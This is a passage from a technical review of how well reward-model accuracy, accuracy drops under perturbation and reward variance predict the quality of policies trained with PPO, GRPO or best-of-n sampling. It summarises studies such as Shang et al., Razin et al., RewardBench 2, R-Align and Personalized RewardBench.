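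Gao and colleagues' results are somewhat more favourable to simple measures. They found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to best-of-1,000 sampling, whatever their size or amount of training data. Unlike accuracy, validation loss (the average penalty on held-out pairs) depends on the reward margins as well as the rankings. Gao and colleagues also used one ground truth for all their proxy reward models, while Wen and colleagues changed it ten times.

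### What this implies for accuracy drops

An accuracy drop measures how many more rankings a reward model gets wrong after a perturbation, but not which ones. Two reward models can each lose ten points of accuracy, one by confusing poor responses with each other and the other by ranking a bad response highest. Wen and colleagues' results suggest measuring the drop on pairs that resemble what the policy will produce, which for PPO means pairs that include very good responses. Using several responses per prompt would also reduce noise in the accuracies before and after perturbation, and therefore in the drop.

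Even in the simple noise model, the effect of an accuracy drop depends on the starting accuracy and on whether policy training includes the perturbed inputs. If it does, a fall from 90% to 80% accuracy reduces the share of gain kept by 14 percentage points, while a fall from 70% to 60% reduces it by 28. If training uses only clean inputs, the result depends only on the original accuracy, so the drop has no effect.

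Accuracy drops might also explain some of the remaining variation. Reward models with similar accuracy produced policies that performed differently, so the reward models must differ in some way that accuracy misses. One plausible difference is how much they rely on surface features, which a perturbation might reveal. Wen and colleagues paraphrased test prompts to see how the overall correlation changed, but they did not compare each reward model's accuracy drop with its policy's results.

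Their reward models would not be ideal for such a test, because random label flips mainly weaken preferences. Suppose people prefer one response to another 90% of the time. After 15% of the labels are flipped, the labels still favour that response 78% of the time. A reward model with unlimited data would learn a margin of 1.27 instead of 2.20 and rank the pair the same way. With limited data, the flips cause scattered mistakes, but they don't systematically teach the reward model to favour long answers or boxed results. Real annotators' errors depend on the content of the responses, so a reward model can learn those errors as a rule, and perturbations are meant to expose such systematic weaknesses.

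The synthetic ground truth also hides some reward model errors. All ten reward models share a base model and nearly all their training data, so they probably share blind spots. If all ten overrate confident-sounding answers, the proxies agree with the ground truth about those answers, and a policy that learns to sound confident has no measured regret. People judging the same policy might notice the problem at once. A typo could also cause the same error in the ground truth and the proxy, so studies that measure accuracy drops with this design should take the ground truth rankings from the original inputs, not the perturbed ones.

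## Thirteen reward models and four language models: which ranking errors matter to training

Wen and colleagues found that reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of quite different quality. One possible reason is that some ranking errors affect training much more than others. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues worked out in theory which errors matter. They then trained four language models with 13 reward models each to test an accuracy measure that ignores errors likely to be harmless. This measure usually predicted the training results better than plain accuracy did, but neither predicted them reliably.

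### How a score changes the policy

PPO is a policy gradient method, a type of algorithm that adjusts the policy in the direction that raises its average reward fastest. Shang and colleagues analysed a simplified version with one prompt, a fixed list of possible responses, exact gradients and very small steps.

The policy assigns every response a number called a logit, and the response's probability is proportional to e^logit. If training raises the logit of response y slightly, y becomes more likely and all the others become less likely. The policy's average reward then changes in proportion to

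π(y) × (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the probability of y, r(y) is its score and V is the average score of the policy's responses. The difference r(y) − V is the advantage of y. Policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to its effect on the average reward, so this product is also the speed at which the logit of y changes. A response's logit rises only if the response scores above the policy's current average, and it rises slowly if the policy rarely produces that response.

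A real language model can't adjust each response separately, because similar responses depend on the same internal features. The general equation allows for this:

speed of y's logit = sum over all responses z of π(z) × (r(z) − V) × similarity(z, y)

The similarity of two responses here is the inner product of their feature vectors. A high score for one response therefore also raises the logits of similar responses.

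### Errors that do little harm, and one that helps

If a reward model gives a poor response the wrong score, but the score is still below the average, V, the response has a negative advantage and training correctly pushes its logit down. V doesn't fall during this idealised training, so the advantage stays negative. Shang and colleagues call such an error benign. An error that puts the best response below V is not benign, because the policy then learns to avoid that response.

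An error is also benign if the policy is very unlikely to produce the wrongly scored response, since π(y) multiplies the error's effect. But the proof's threshold for "very unlikely" shrinks exponentially with the length of training, so the result offers little reassurance about long runs.

Most surprisingly, an error can speed up learning. The following example uses the rewards from one of their simulations but merges its three worst responses into one. At first, the policy rarely produces the good response. The reward model either scores everything correctly or wrongly gives the mediocre response the lowest score.

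| Response | Starting probability | Correct score | Advantage | Speed of logit | Score with error | Advantage | Speed of logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5% | 1 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1 | 1.9 | 0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.40 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.050 |
| Bad | 45% | −1 | −1.0 | −0.45 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.045 |

With correct scores, the mediocre response's logit rises eight times as fast as the good one's, because the policy produces it ten times as often. The policy soon gives the mediocre response nearly all its probability, and the good response falls to about 1%. V is then close to 0.8, so every likely response has an advantage near zero and learning almost stops. With the error, only the good response has a positive advantage, so the policy shifts probability directly to it.

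Whether the error helps depends on when training stops. In a numerical solution of the equation, the policy reaches an average true reward of 0.9 after about 13 units of training time with the error, and after more than 500 with correct scores. For roughly the first ten units, however, the correct scores give the better policy, because they quickly move it from bad responses to mediocre ones.

The same arithmetic also describes a harmful error. If the middle response has a true reward of −1 and the reward model scores it 0.8, the policy gets stuck on a bad response, even though the reward model still ranks the good one highest. A more familiar harmful error is scoring a bad response above the best one, which can lead the policy to produce the bad response permanently.

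These results depend on the example's assumption that the three responses are unrelated. If the good and mediocre responses share many features, rewarding the mediocre one also raises the logit of the good one, and the error may no longer help. If their features oppose each other, the policy is drawn more strongly to the mediocre response and may never reach the good one.

Shang and colleagues saw a similar effect in real language models. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, prompts with two extra constraints, such as starting with a verb and having each word begin with the next letter of the alphabet. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. Rewarding the policy only when it met both constraints could teach it both, but this was less dependable, and in roughly half the runs the policy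 learned neither.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Harm-aware accuracy counts a pair as correct if

score of rejected response < the larger of (score of preferred response, V)

A wrong ranking therefore counts as an error only if the rejected response scores at least as high as the policy's average for that prompt. Shang and colleagues calculated this average, V, from ten responses sampled from the policy for each prompt. Because V depends on the policy, the same reward model can have a different harm-aware accuracy for each policy.

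They also tried a version of each measure that gives more weight to pairs whose responses the policy is likely to produce, on the argument that errors on unlikely responses do little harm.

### The 13 reward models compared

The reward models are public and cover a wide range of scores on RewardBench 2. This makes the comparison closer to a developer's real choice than Wen and colleagues' experiment, in which the reward models differed only in their share of flipped labels. Shang and colleagues took the training prompts from UltraFeedback and used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. They used four responses per prompt and ran every combination of policy and reward model three times, for a total of 156 training runs.

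The next table shows the Spearman correlation between each measure and the policy's gain in true reward, calculated from the rounded results for each reward model. The number in brackets is the selection regret, which is the share of the best available gain that a developer would lose by picking the reward model with the highest value of that measure.

| Policy | Plain accuracy | Weighted | Harm-aware | Harm-aware and weighted |
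|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 (26%) | 0.10 (26%) | 0.29 (0%) | 0.30 (0%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 (18%) | 0.02 (18%) | 0.39 (0%) | 0.33 (0%) |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 (16%) | −0.07 (16%) | −0.19 (22%) | 0.12 (16%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 (3%) | 0.29 (3%) | 0.34 (3%) | 0.29 (3%) |

Harm-aware accuracy predicts much better than plain accuracy for the smaller Llama model, somewhat better for the larger one, and about equally well for the other two models. For Qwen, the two accuracies never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points, probably because it has had no instruction training and its responses score so low on average that few rejected responses score below that average.

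With 13 reward models, a correlation must be about 0.56 to be statistically significant, and none of the 16 is. The selection regrets are fragile too. Every measure picks either GRM-Llama3.2-3B or Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B. On the 500 training prompts used to compute the accuracies, harm-aware accuracy separates these two reward models by two pairs for the larger Llama policy, four for the smaller one and one for OLMo. A few different pairs could have changed a regret from 0% to 26%.

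It was also hard to tell how well plain accuracy predicts policy performance, because all 13 reward models scored between 78% and 86%. But the narrow range was not the only problem, because the same reward model could improve one language model and harm another. internlm2-1_8b-reward, whose accuracy of 83% is about average for the group, produced the largest gain in true reward of all 13 for OLMo, yet it made the smaller Llama model and Qwen worse than before training. When a GPT model compared each trained policy with its starting version, the win rates were 70% for the larger Llama model, 63% for OLMo, 19% for Qwen and 0.9% for the smaller Llama model. No single number for this reward model, whether an accuracy or an accuracy drop, could have predicted all four results.

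Weighting by probability raised the correlation in some cases and lowered it in others. Shang and colleagues conclude that errors on unlikely responses are not the main reason accuracy predicts poorly. Their test is rather weak, though, because they adjust the probabilities for length. If two responses are each 200 tokens long and the policy gives their tokens average probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the first response is about 10¹⁹ times as likely as the second but gets only 1.25 times the weight. The adjustment avoids a bias against long responses, but it also removes most of the differences that should matter according to the theory.

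### Other prompts, another ground truth and a GPT judge

Shang and colleagues repeated the comparison under other conditions.

| Change to the experiment | Policy | Plain accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from WildChat | Llama 1B | −0.27 | −0.15 |
| Skywork-V2-Llama-8B as ground truth | Llama 1B | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| GPT judge | Llama 3B | −0.09 | −0.06 |
| GPT judge | Llama 1B | 0.01 | 0.55 |
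| GPT judge | OLMo | −0.24 | −0.23 |
| GPT judge | Qwen | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Both measures did far better with the Skywork ground truth. Five of the 13 reward models belonged to the same family as that ground truth and produced the five largest gains, so family resemblance explains part of the result, but only part. Among the other eight, the correlations are still about 0.51 for plain accuracy and 0.67 for harm-aware accuracy. A study's choice of ground truth can evidently determine whether it finds accuracy nearly useless or very useful.

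The source of the test pairs matters as much. When Shang and colleagues measured plain accuracy on RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts, still using ArmoRM's preferences as labels, the correlations were −0.24 and −0.40 for the larger and smaller Llama models, −0.89 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen. For OLMo, the benchmark ranked the reward models in nearly reverse order. Accuracy drops may have the same problem, since reWordBench calculates them on the original RewardBench pairs, which also differ from the prompts and responses in any particular training run.

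### Which perturbation errors should matter

Shang and colleagues did not perturb any inputs, so what follows is an inference from their theory. The theory suggests that the errors behind an accuracy drop have very different effects on training.

Some changes in score have no effect. If a typo in the prompt lowers the score of every response by 0.5, V also falls by 0.5, so neither the ranking nor any advantage changes. *MMR1* (2025), which studies how to choose training prompts for models that handle images and text, states more generally that subtracting any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the expected update unchanged.

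Whether a reversed ranking matters to training depends partly on the policy's average score on the prompt. In the paraphrase from the earlier worked example, the preferred response scored 0.6 and the rejected one 0.9. If the policy's average score on that prompt is 1.4, both responses have negative advantages, and training discourages both. If the average is 0.2, training encourages both, and it encourages the worse one more strongly if the two start out equally likely. The error adds the same amount to the accuracy drop in both cases.

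For a ranking error to affect training, the policy must also be able to produce the misjudged text. A reward model may misjudge responses full of characters from other alphabets, but a policy that never writes such characters has almost no chance of being rewarded for them. Training can more easily reinforce a style that the policy already uses. If the style adds 1.0 to a response's advantage, training pushes it 100 times as hard when it appears in 10% of responses as when it appears in 0.1%. Responses in the same style also share features even when they answer different prompts, so under the general equation their updates reinforce one another, whereas scattered errors partly cancel out.

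The misleading code comments in reWordBench include both cases. A policy could easily learn to write "# good", but it is unlikely to write "# bad" after every line of a good program, so the "# bad" comments hardly matter in training.

Harm-aware accuracy suggests a better way to measure the drop, which is to count a reversed ranking only if the wrongly favoured response scores above the policy's average, and to weight perturbations by how often the policy produces that kind of text. This measure would be specific to one policy and would still not account for errors that help training. If rewording lowers the score of a common but mediocre response, the accuracy drop grows, but training might reach a good response sooner.

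### How an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly

A reward model can slow training even without ranking errors. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can rank every response correctly and still give all the likely ones nearly the same score. Every advantage is then close to zero, and so is every update. They describe the objective as flat, meaning that the policy can change in any direction with little effect on its average reward.

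They measure this by reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's responses to one prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to (reward variance)^(−1/3). Reducing the variance to a thousandth makes this lower bound ten times as large. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't have this problem, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

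To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a policy based on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model. The five differed in how much of their training data came from the policy's own responses. A sixth was the ground truth, ArmoRM, with its scores divided by 1,000 on half the prompts, which preserves every ranking. The researchers put all the models' scores on a common scale before comparing them.

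| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half policy responses, half UltraFeedback | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Ground truth with compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

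The compressed ground truth raised the true reward more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Early in training, one of the imperfect models produced a higher true reward than the ground truth did. This advantage was temporary, because with longer training the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and sometimes fell. Policies trained on accurate reward models also usually reached a given true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the starting policy.

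After half a pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a Spearman correlation of 0.71 with the gain in true reward, compared with 0.20 for accuracy on the policy's responses. In four variations of the experiment, with a smaller policy and different data, ground truth or scaling, the correlation for reward variance ranged from 0.09 to 0.60. With only six reward models, even 0.71 isn't statistically significant. The evidence that variance predicts how fast the proxy reward rises is much stronger, with correlations from 0.49 to 1.00.

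A larger rise in proxy reward may not bring a larger rise in true reward if the reward model's scores are wrong. In a separate comparison of four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy. For a policy based on Pythia-1B, it produced the largest rise in proxy reward but the smallest in true reward.

High initial reward variance isn't always necessary for fast learning either. In the three-response example above, the error that speeds learning lowers the initial variance from 0.82 to 0.19. Training with correct scores slows down later, when the policy mostly produces the mediocre response and the variance has fallen to about 0.01.

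### Could lost confidence slow the policy's learning?

Reward variance may explain Zang and colleagues' finding that suitability risk, which reflects lost confidence, is associated with worse results from perturbed training. If a policy gives each of two responses half its probability, the reward variance is the square of half the margin. In the earlier example, a typo reduces the margin from 1.2 to 0.4, so confidence falls from 0.77 to 0.60 and reward variance falls from 0.36 to 0.04. The reward model still ranks the pair correctly, but the policy's logits initially change only a third as fast. After the same number of training steps, a policy trained on such scores would have learned less than one trained on clean scores, and would tend to lose to it.

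Confidence can fall without the variance falling, though. If the perturbation changed the margin from 1.2 to −1.2, confidence would fall to 0.23 but the variance would stay at 0.36, so the policy would learn just as fast in the wrong direction. Random noise in the scores can even raise the variance while lowering confidence. In addition, Zang and colleagues measured confidence on benchmark pairs, whereas reward variance depends on the policy's own responses. A direct test would measure how much the perturbation changes the variance of those responses' scores, and check whether that change predicts the win rates better than suitability risk does.

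The explanation also depends on how the training algorithm scales rewards. Many developers normalise rewards by subtracting an average and dividing by a standard deviation. Razin and colleagues used one average and one standard deviation for all prompts, while Shang and colleagues recalculated them for each training batch. If a perturbation shrinks every margin to a third, normalising the perturbed scores restores the margins to their original size, so the lost confidence would not affect training. If the perturbation shrinks the margins for only some prompts, those margins remain small relative to the rest.

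Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used policy gradient method, normally divides by a separate standard deviation for each prompt, so it restores the margins even in that case. But the division enlarges noise as well as differences in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) separates a score's variance into a part due to quality and a part due to noise. If noise contributes 0.04 and quality 0.36, noise makes up 10% of the total. If a perturbation cuts the quality part to 0.04, noise makes up half. GRPO's updates would be as large as before, but much less of each update would favour better responses.

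The experiments in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* fit this account. With a Bradley-Terry-style reward model, removing the division by the standard deviation raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, from 57.0% to 61.2%. Removing it made little difference with exact right-or-wrong rewards in mathematics. *RAGEN-2* (2026) similarly derives that the unavoidable noise in GRPO's update for a prompt is inversely proportional to the prompt's reward variance. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues instead that dividing by each prompt's standard deviation adapts the step size to the prompt and speeds up learning. Its experiments used the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, where a program can check the answers, so the benefit may not carry over to noisy reward models.

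There is little direct evidence on whether better confidence estimates produce better policies. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) compared two judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model, one of which is their company's product. Each judge estimated the probability that a policy's answer to a mathematics problem was correct. They trained with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the probabilities directly affected the updates. On the policy's own answers, the company's judge had about half the calibration error of the other, 0.074 against 0.141. But their hypothesis, which included the claim that this judge would produce the better policy, was only partly supported by their own rating.

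## Validating reward model benchmarks: how other measures compare with accuracy

Researchers who propose a new measure of reward models usually try to show that it predicts how well the resulting policies perform. Five more studies provide evidence on how well such measures do this. In the largest test, ordinary accuracy predicted the results of best-of-n sampling well. For policies trained with PPO, the high correlations between these measures and performance come from small samples and often depend on one or two reward models.

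None of the five studies was designed to test accuracy drops. Frick and colleagues compare many measures using policies that people judged. *RewardBench 2* compares accuracy with the results of best-of-n sampling and PPO. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also checks the reasons a reward model gives for its choice. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model recognises what an individual user wants. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Nvidia chose a reward model, but gives no correlation.

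| Study | Measure | Reward models | Optimiser | Judge of the policies | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Accuracy | 9 | DPO | People | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| *RewardBench 2* | Accuracy | 113 | Best of 16 | 7 benchmarks | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| *RewardBench 2* | Accuracy | 17 | PPO | 9 benchmarks | −0.04 (Spearman) | −0.52 to 0.46 |
| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy | 7 | PPO | 8 benchmarks | 0.37 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
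| Lai and colleagues | Accuracy with correct reasons | 7 | PPO | 8 benchmarks | 0.95 | 0.68 to 0.99 |
| Ma and colleagues | Accuracy on personal preferences | 6 | Best of 16 | Language model | 0.26 (Spearman) | −0.72 to 0.89 |
| Ma and colleagues | Accuracy on personal preferences | 6 | PPO | Language model | 0.37 (Spearman) | −0.65 to 0.91 |

The other coefficients are Pearson's. The intervals use the Fisher transformation, and the PPO coefficient for *RewardBench 2* follows from its published scores.

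### Nine policies judged by people

Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), has two parts. One contains 16,038 pairs of responses that Chatbot Arena users voted on. The other contains 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and a program can check which responses are correct.

Accuracy on the voted pairs was the best predictor of how the nine DPO policies did in the later vote. Measures of how confidently a reward model ranks 20 well-known language models predicted it less well. The published scores for the full set of pairs give correlations of 0.71 for accuracy, 0.40 for separability (how many pairs of language models the reward model can tell apart statistically) and 0.12 for confidence agreement (how well those distinctions match people's). The comparison provides little evidence about suitability risk because it involved no perturbed inputs.

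Frick and colleagues compared at least 74 combinations of metric and prompt category on the same nine policies, so the best ones probably did well partly by chance. They found that a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories predicted policy performance better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. Their explanation is that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. This resembles the argument for measuring accuracy drops, but they found the pattern and measured its strength on the same nine models.

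Two reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, had the highest accuracy on the voted pairs and produced the two best policies. Without them, the correlation for accuracy falls from 0.71 to 0.28, so the evidence for PPE among the other seven reward models is weak. Four of PPE's authors also worked on the Athene project, but the drop doesn't prove that the benchmark favours their models, because removing the best performers narrows the range and would weaken most correlations.

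Across the same nine policies, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the human votes. But the researchers had picked the reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so those scores varied little.

### When a high score fails to carry over

Most prompts in *RewardBench 2* come with one good response and three bad ones, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. For the best-of-n test, each of 113 reward models chose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model fine-tuned on instructions. The correlation of 0.87 is precise for this field, although the sample includes related models that the benchmark's developers trained. *RewardBench 2* also tried stronger language models, but they answered correctly so often that the choice of reward model made little difference.

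For PPO, they trained the same Tulu model with 17 of their own reward models. They tried several settings for each reward model and kept the best result. The Tulu model averaged 54.1 on the nine benchmarks before PPO.

| Reward models | Number | *RewardBench 2* score | Policy score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model family and similar prompts to the policy's | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
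| The same, but with very low scores | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
| Trained only on prompts from another dataset | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

A very low benchmark score was a useful warning of a poor policy. But among the nine matched and reasonably accurate reward models, benchmark scores differed by almost 19 points while policy scores differed by only 1.2. The highest-scoring reward model raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5, probably because its base model differed from the policy's, yet it gave the best result of the 17 reward models in best-of-16 sampling.

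The Pearson correlation across the 17 is 0.72, which sounds respectable, but it falls to 0.21 without the single worst reward model. *RewardBench 2* also gives the same reward models' scores on other benchmarks, so one can calculate how well each ranks the PPO policies:

| Predictor | Spearman, all 17 | Spearman, 12 matched reward models |
|---|---|---|
| *RewardBench 2* | −0.04 | 0.44 |
| RewardBench | −0.07 | 0.49 |
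| RM-Bench | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| PPE, voted pairs | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Best-of-16 result | 0.13 | 0.54 |

No correlation in the table is statistically significant. The choice of benchmark matters much less than whether the reward model matches the policy. Even the best-of-16 results barely predict the PPO results across all 17 reward models, so a study that replaced PPO with best-of-n sampling to save compute could rank reward models wrongly. Wen and colleagues likewise found PPO harder to predict.

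Wang and colleagues at Nvidia had a similar experience when they used RewardBench to select a reward model for GRPO training. Reward models with low scores usually led to poorly aligned policies, but the one with the highest score did not always produce the best policy on alignment benchmarks. They attribute this mismatch to both the benchmark and the randomness of training. They also found that prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data could destabilize the policy's training or even make it collapse, so they trained the policy on prompts from that data.

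Their results also depended on which benchmark scored the policy. Training an 8-billion-parameter policy on their chosen reward model raised its score on ArenaHard, where a GPT-4 model judges the responses, from 70.0 to 90.1. The same training lowered its score on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow exact instructions, from 70.8 to 50.1. A measure that predicts ArenaHard scores could therefore fail to predict IFEval scores, or even correlate negatively with them.

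*Nemotron-Cascade* provides indirect evidence on robustness. Smaller reward models were more sensitive to a response's style than larger ones, and the ArenaHard scores of policies trained on them fell more when the scoring corrected for style. This is consistent with sensitivity to surface features carrying over to the policy. But the larger reward models were also more accurate, so the comparison can't separate the effect of robustness from that of accuracy.

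### Checking the reward model's reasons

Lai and colleagues studied generative reward models, which write an analysis of two responses before picking the better one. Such a model can pick the better response for a bad reason. In their example, a user describes freezing during a presentation, and the model picks the kinder response because that response has bullet points.

The reward models RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B had nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences (74.7% and 74.1%). With PPO, the policy trained on Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained on RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose. RRM-32B had given unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B.

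This led to the fidelity score:

fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct choices with unsound reasons)

For RRM-32B, that is 74.7% × (1 − 0.59), or 30.6%. Gemini-3-Pro, a Google model, writes a reference explanation for each pair and then judges whether the reward model's analysis identifies the same decisive difference. People checked 53 of these judgments, all about one reward model's reasoning, and mostly agreed with them (F1 score of 0.90). Gemini-3-Pro also graded its own reasoning and judged it unsound for only 5.6% of its correct choices on HelpSteer3, less than half the rate for any other model. It may be better at the task, but it was also comparing its reasoning with explanations it had written itself.

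On HelpSteer3, the correlation with policy performance was 0.366 for accuracy and 0.947 for the fidelity score, and the pattern was the same on two other sets of pairs. The paper doesn't state how many reward models these figures cover, but five of the six published coefficients fit a sample of seven. Six of these models appear in its main table of policy results, and the seventh is RRM-32B. Williams's test for the difference between the two HelpSteer3 correlations gives a p-value of about 0.07.

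RRM-32B's failure inspired the measure, and Lai and colleagues trained two of the other reward models, called R-Align, to pass a version of the same check. The next table shows how much the HelpSteer3 correlations depend on these three of the seven models.

| Reward models included | Number | Accuracy | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| Without RRM-32B | 6 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
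| Without RRM-32B and the two R-Align models | 4 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

The fidelity score's advantage over accuracy comes entirely from the three models that are unsuitable for an independent test, though four reward models are too few to show that accuracy is the better predictor. In one small counterexample, ordinary training on preference labels raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5% and lowered its fidelity score from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the resulting policy was slightly better, at 59.4 against 59.1.

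The stronger evidence in *R-Align* comes from changing the reward model's training. Rewarding sound reasons as well as training on labels, rather than training on labels alone, raised the average policy score by 2.1 points with the 8-billion-parameter reward model and 2.3 points with the 14-billion-parameter one. The paper reports one policy per reward model, so it is unclear how much of this increase could be chance. The policies' gains over the starting policy came mainly from tests of general conversation. On the four tests of mathematics, science and code, each of the six policies in the main table averaged slightly below the starting policy.

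### Six reward models and personal preferences

Personalized RewardBench contains 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points the user wants covered. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one response that covers these points and one that avoids them. The reward models receive neither the list nor the user's history, so they can choose correctly only where the user's wishes overlap with general quality or the question hints at them.

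Ma and colleagues compared their benchmark with policy results using six reward models, three from the Skywork V2 series and three from InternLM2. The policy was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model. With PPO, the benchmark's Spearman correlation with policy results was 0.37 (p-value about 0.5). Two earlier personalised benchmarks had correlations of 0.03 and 0.14, but six reward models are too few to establish that these differ from 0.37.

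A single model again has a large effect on the correlation. The smallest InternLM2 model had by far the lowest accuracy, about 54%, but produced the second-best policy. Without that model, the PPO correlation would be 0.90.

Ma and colleagues put more emphasis on NDCG, a ranking measure, on which their benchmark scores 0.93 for PPO and the two rival benchmarks score 0.66 and 0.70. Their version of NDCG gives most of the weight to the best policy. Any ranking of the six reward models that puts the best one first scores at least 0.90, even if the other five are in reverse order. Their benchmark identified the best reward model, but a random guess would do so one time in six.

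They also argue that the ranking is statistically robust because each accuracy is measured on roughly 1,000 pairs per domain. But more pairs can't show whether the same relation would appear with a different set of six reward models.

Their benchmark also shared its questions and criteria with the final test, which should help it predict the results better than its rivals. The judge scored each policy's answers to the benchmark's own questions, using the same lists of points that had defined the preferred responses. This overlap is reasonable for a developer whose goal matches the test, but the result may not apply to other kinds of personalisation.

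The PPO results were erratic too. In 7 of the 18 combinations of reward model and subject area, the trained policy scored below the starting policy. The policy trained on the largest Skywork model scored 0.36 on lifestyle questions and 0.02 on questions about society. Ma and colleagues used no KL penalty, so some policies may have drifted far from sensible answers. One or two more training runs per reward model might change the ranking considerably.

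### Tests on other people's reward models

These studies differ in how many of their reward models came from other groups. Ma and colleagues used only models that other groups had built. Frick and colleagues also took most of theirs from elsewhere, but they searched for the best metric using the same nine reward models on which they reported its correlation. *RewardBench 2* used only its team's own reward models in its PPO test but included many public ones in its best-of-n test.

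A better check is to test a benchmark in someone else's experiment. Scores on PPE's voted pairs had a Spearman correlation of 0.18 with the PPO results in *RewardBench 2*, and accuracy on those pairs had a Pearson correlation of 0.22 with the policies' results in *R-Align*. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2* had a correlation of 0.38 with the policies' results in *R-Align*. In Shang and colleagues' experiment with 13 reward models, the correlation for *RewardBench 2* accuracy was negative for three of four policies. All these correlations are well below the headline results of 0.77 and 0.87.

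Part of the decline reflects a change of optimiser, since the headline results come from DPO and best-of-n sampling, while the outside tests used PPO or a similar method. The outside samples are also small, but a developer planning to use PPO should still give the outside results more weight than the headline ones. These studies include no comparable outside test of the fidelity score, and Zang and colleagues tested suitability risk only in their own experiment, on reward models they had selected by that measure.

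### Accuracy drops in the same data

One of the five studies includes accuracy drops. To rule out that reward models were choosing responses by their style, Ma and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every response and measured accuracy again. They did not compare the changes in accuracy with the policy results, but they published both for the same six reward models.

| Reward model | Accuracy drop (points) | Best-of-16 score | PPO score |
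|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2, 8B | −0.8 | 0.1871 | 0.1419 |
| InternLM2, 20B | −0.3 | 0.1793 | 0.0768 |
| Skywork V2, 1B | 0.7 | 0.1904 | 0.1653 |
| InternLM2, 7B | 0.9 | 0.2261 | 0.3332 |
| InternLM2, 1.8B | 1.2 | 0.2193 | 0.3287 |
| Skywork V2, 3B | 2.1 | 0.1895 | 0.0933 |

Reward models whose accuracy dropped more under paraphrasing tended to produce better policies, the opposite of the prediction. The Spearman correlation is 0.54 for best-of-16 sampling and 0.26 for PPO. Neither is close to significant, and the drops are too small to rank the reward models reliably. The 8B Skywork model's original accuracy is also 62.0% in the paper's paraphrasing test but averages 68.5% in its main results, a gap three times as large as the biggest drop. These data therefore don't support the prediction and are at most weak evidence against it.

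The nine policies that people judged offer a better way to test this. Three of their reward models also appear in reWordBench, where their accuracy fell by an average of 9.8, 11.6 and 14.7 points under naturalistic perturbations. The corresponding policies scored 1176, 1173 and 1173 on Chatbot Arena, but these differences are far too small to distinguish with the available votes. Researchers could measure the accuracy drops of the other six reward models and compare all nine drops with the existing votes, without training new policies.

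## Training reward models to be robust: does the policy improve?

Existing reward models differ in base model, training data, size and developer as well as in accuracy drop, and any of these differences could affect the policy. To test whether robustness itself matters, researchers can train one reward model normally and another with a method that makes it more robust, then train a policy on each. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 did this with reinforcement learning. In all four, the policy trained on the more robust reward model was at least slightly better, but the gains in quality were mostly small, and making the reward model even more robust didn't reliably improve the policy further.

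### What an intervention can isolate

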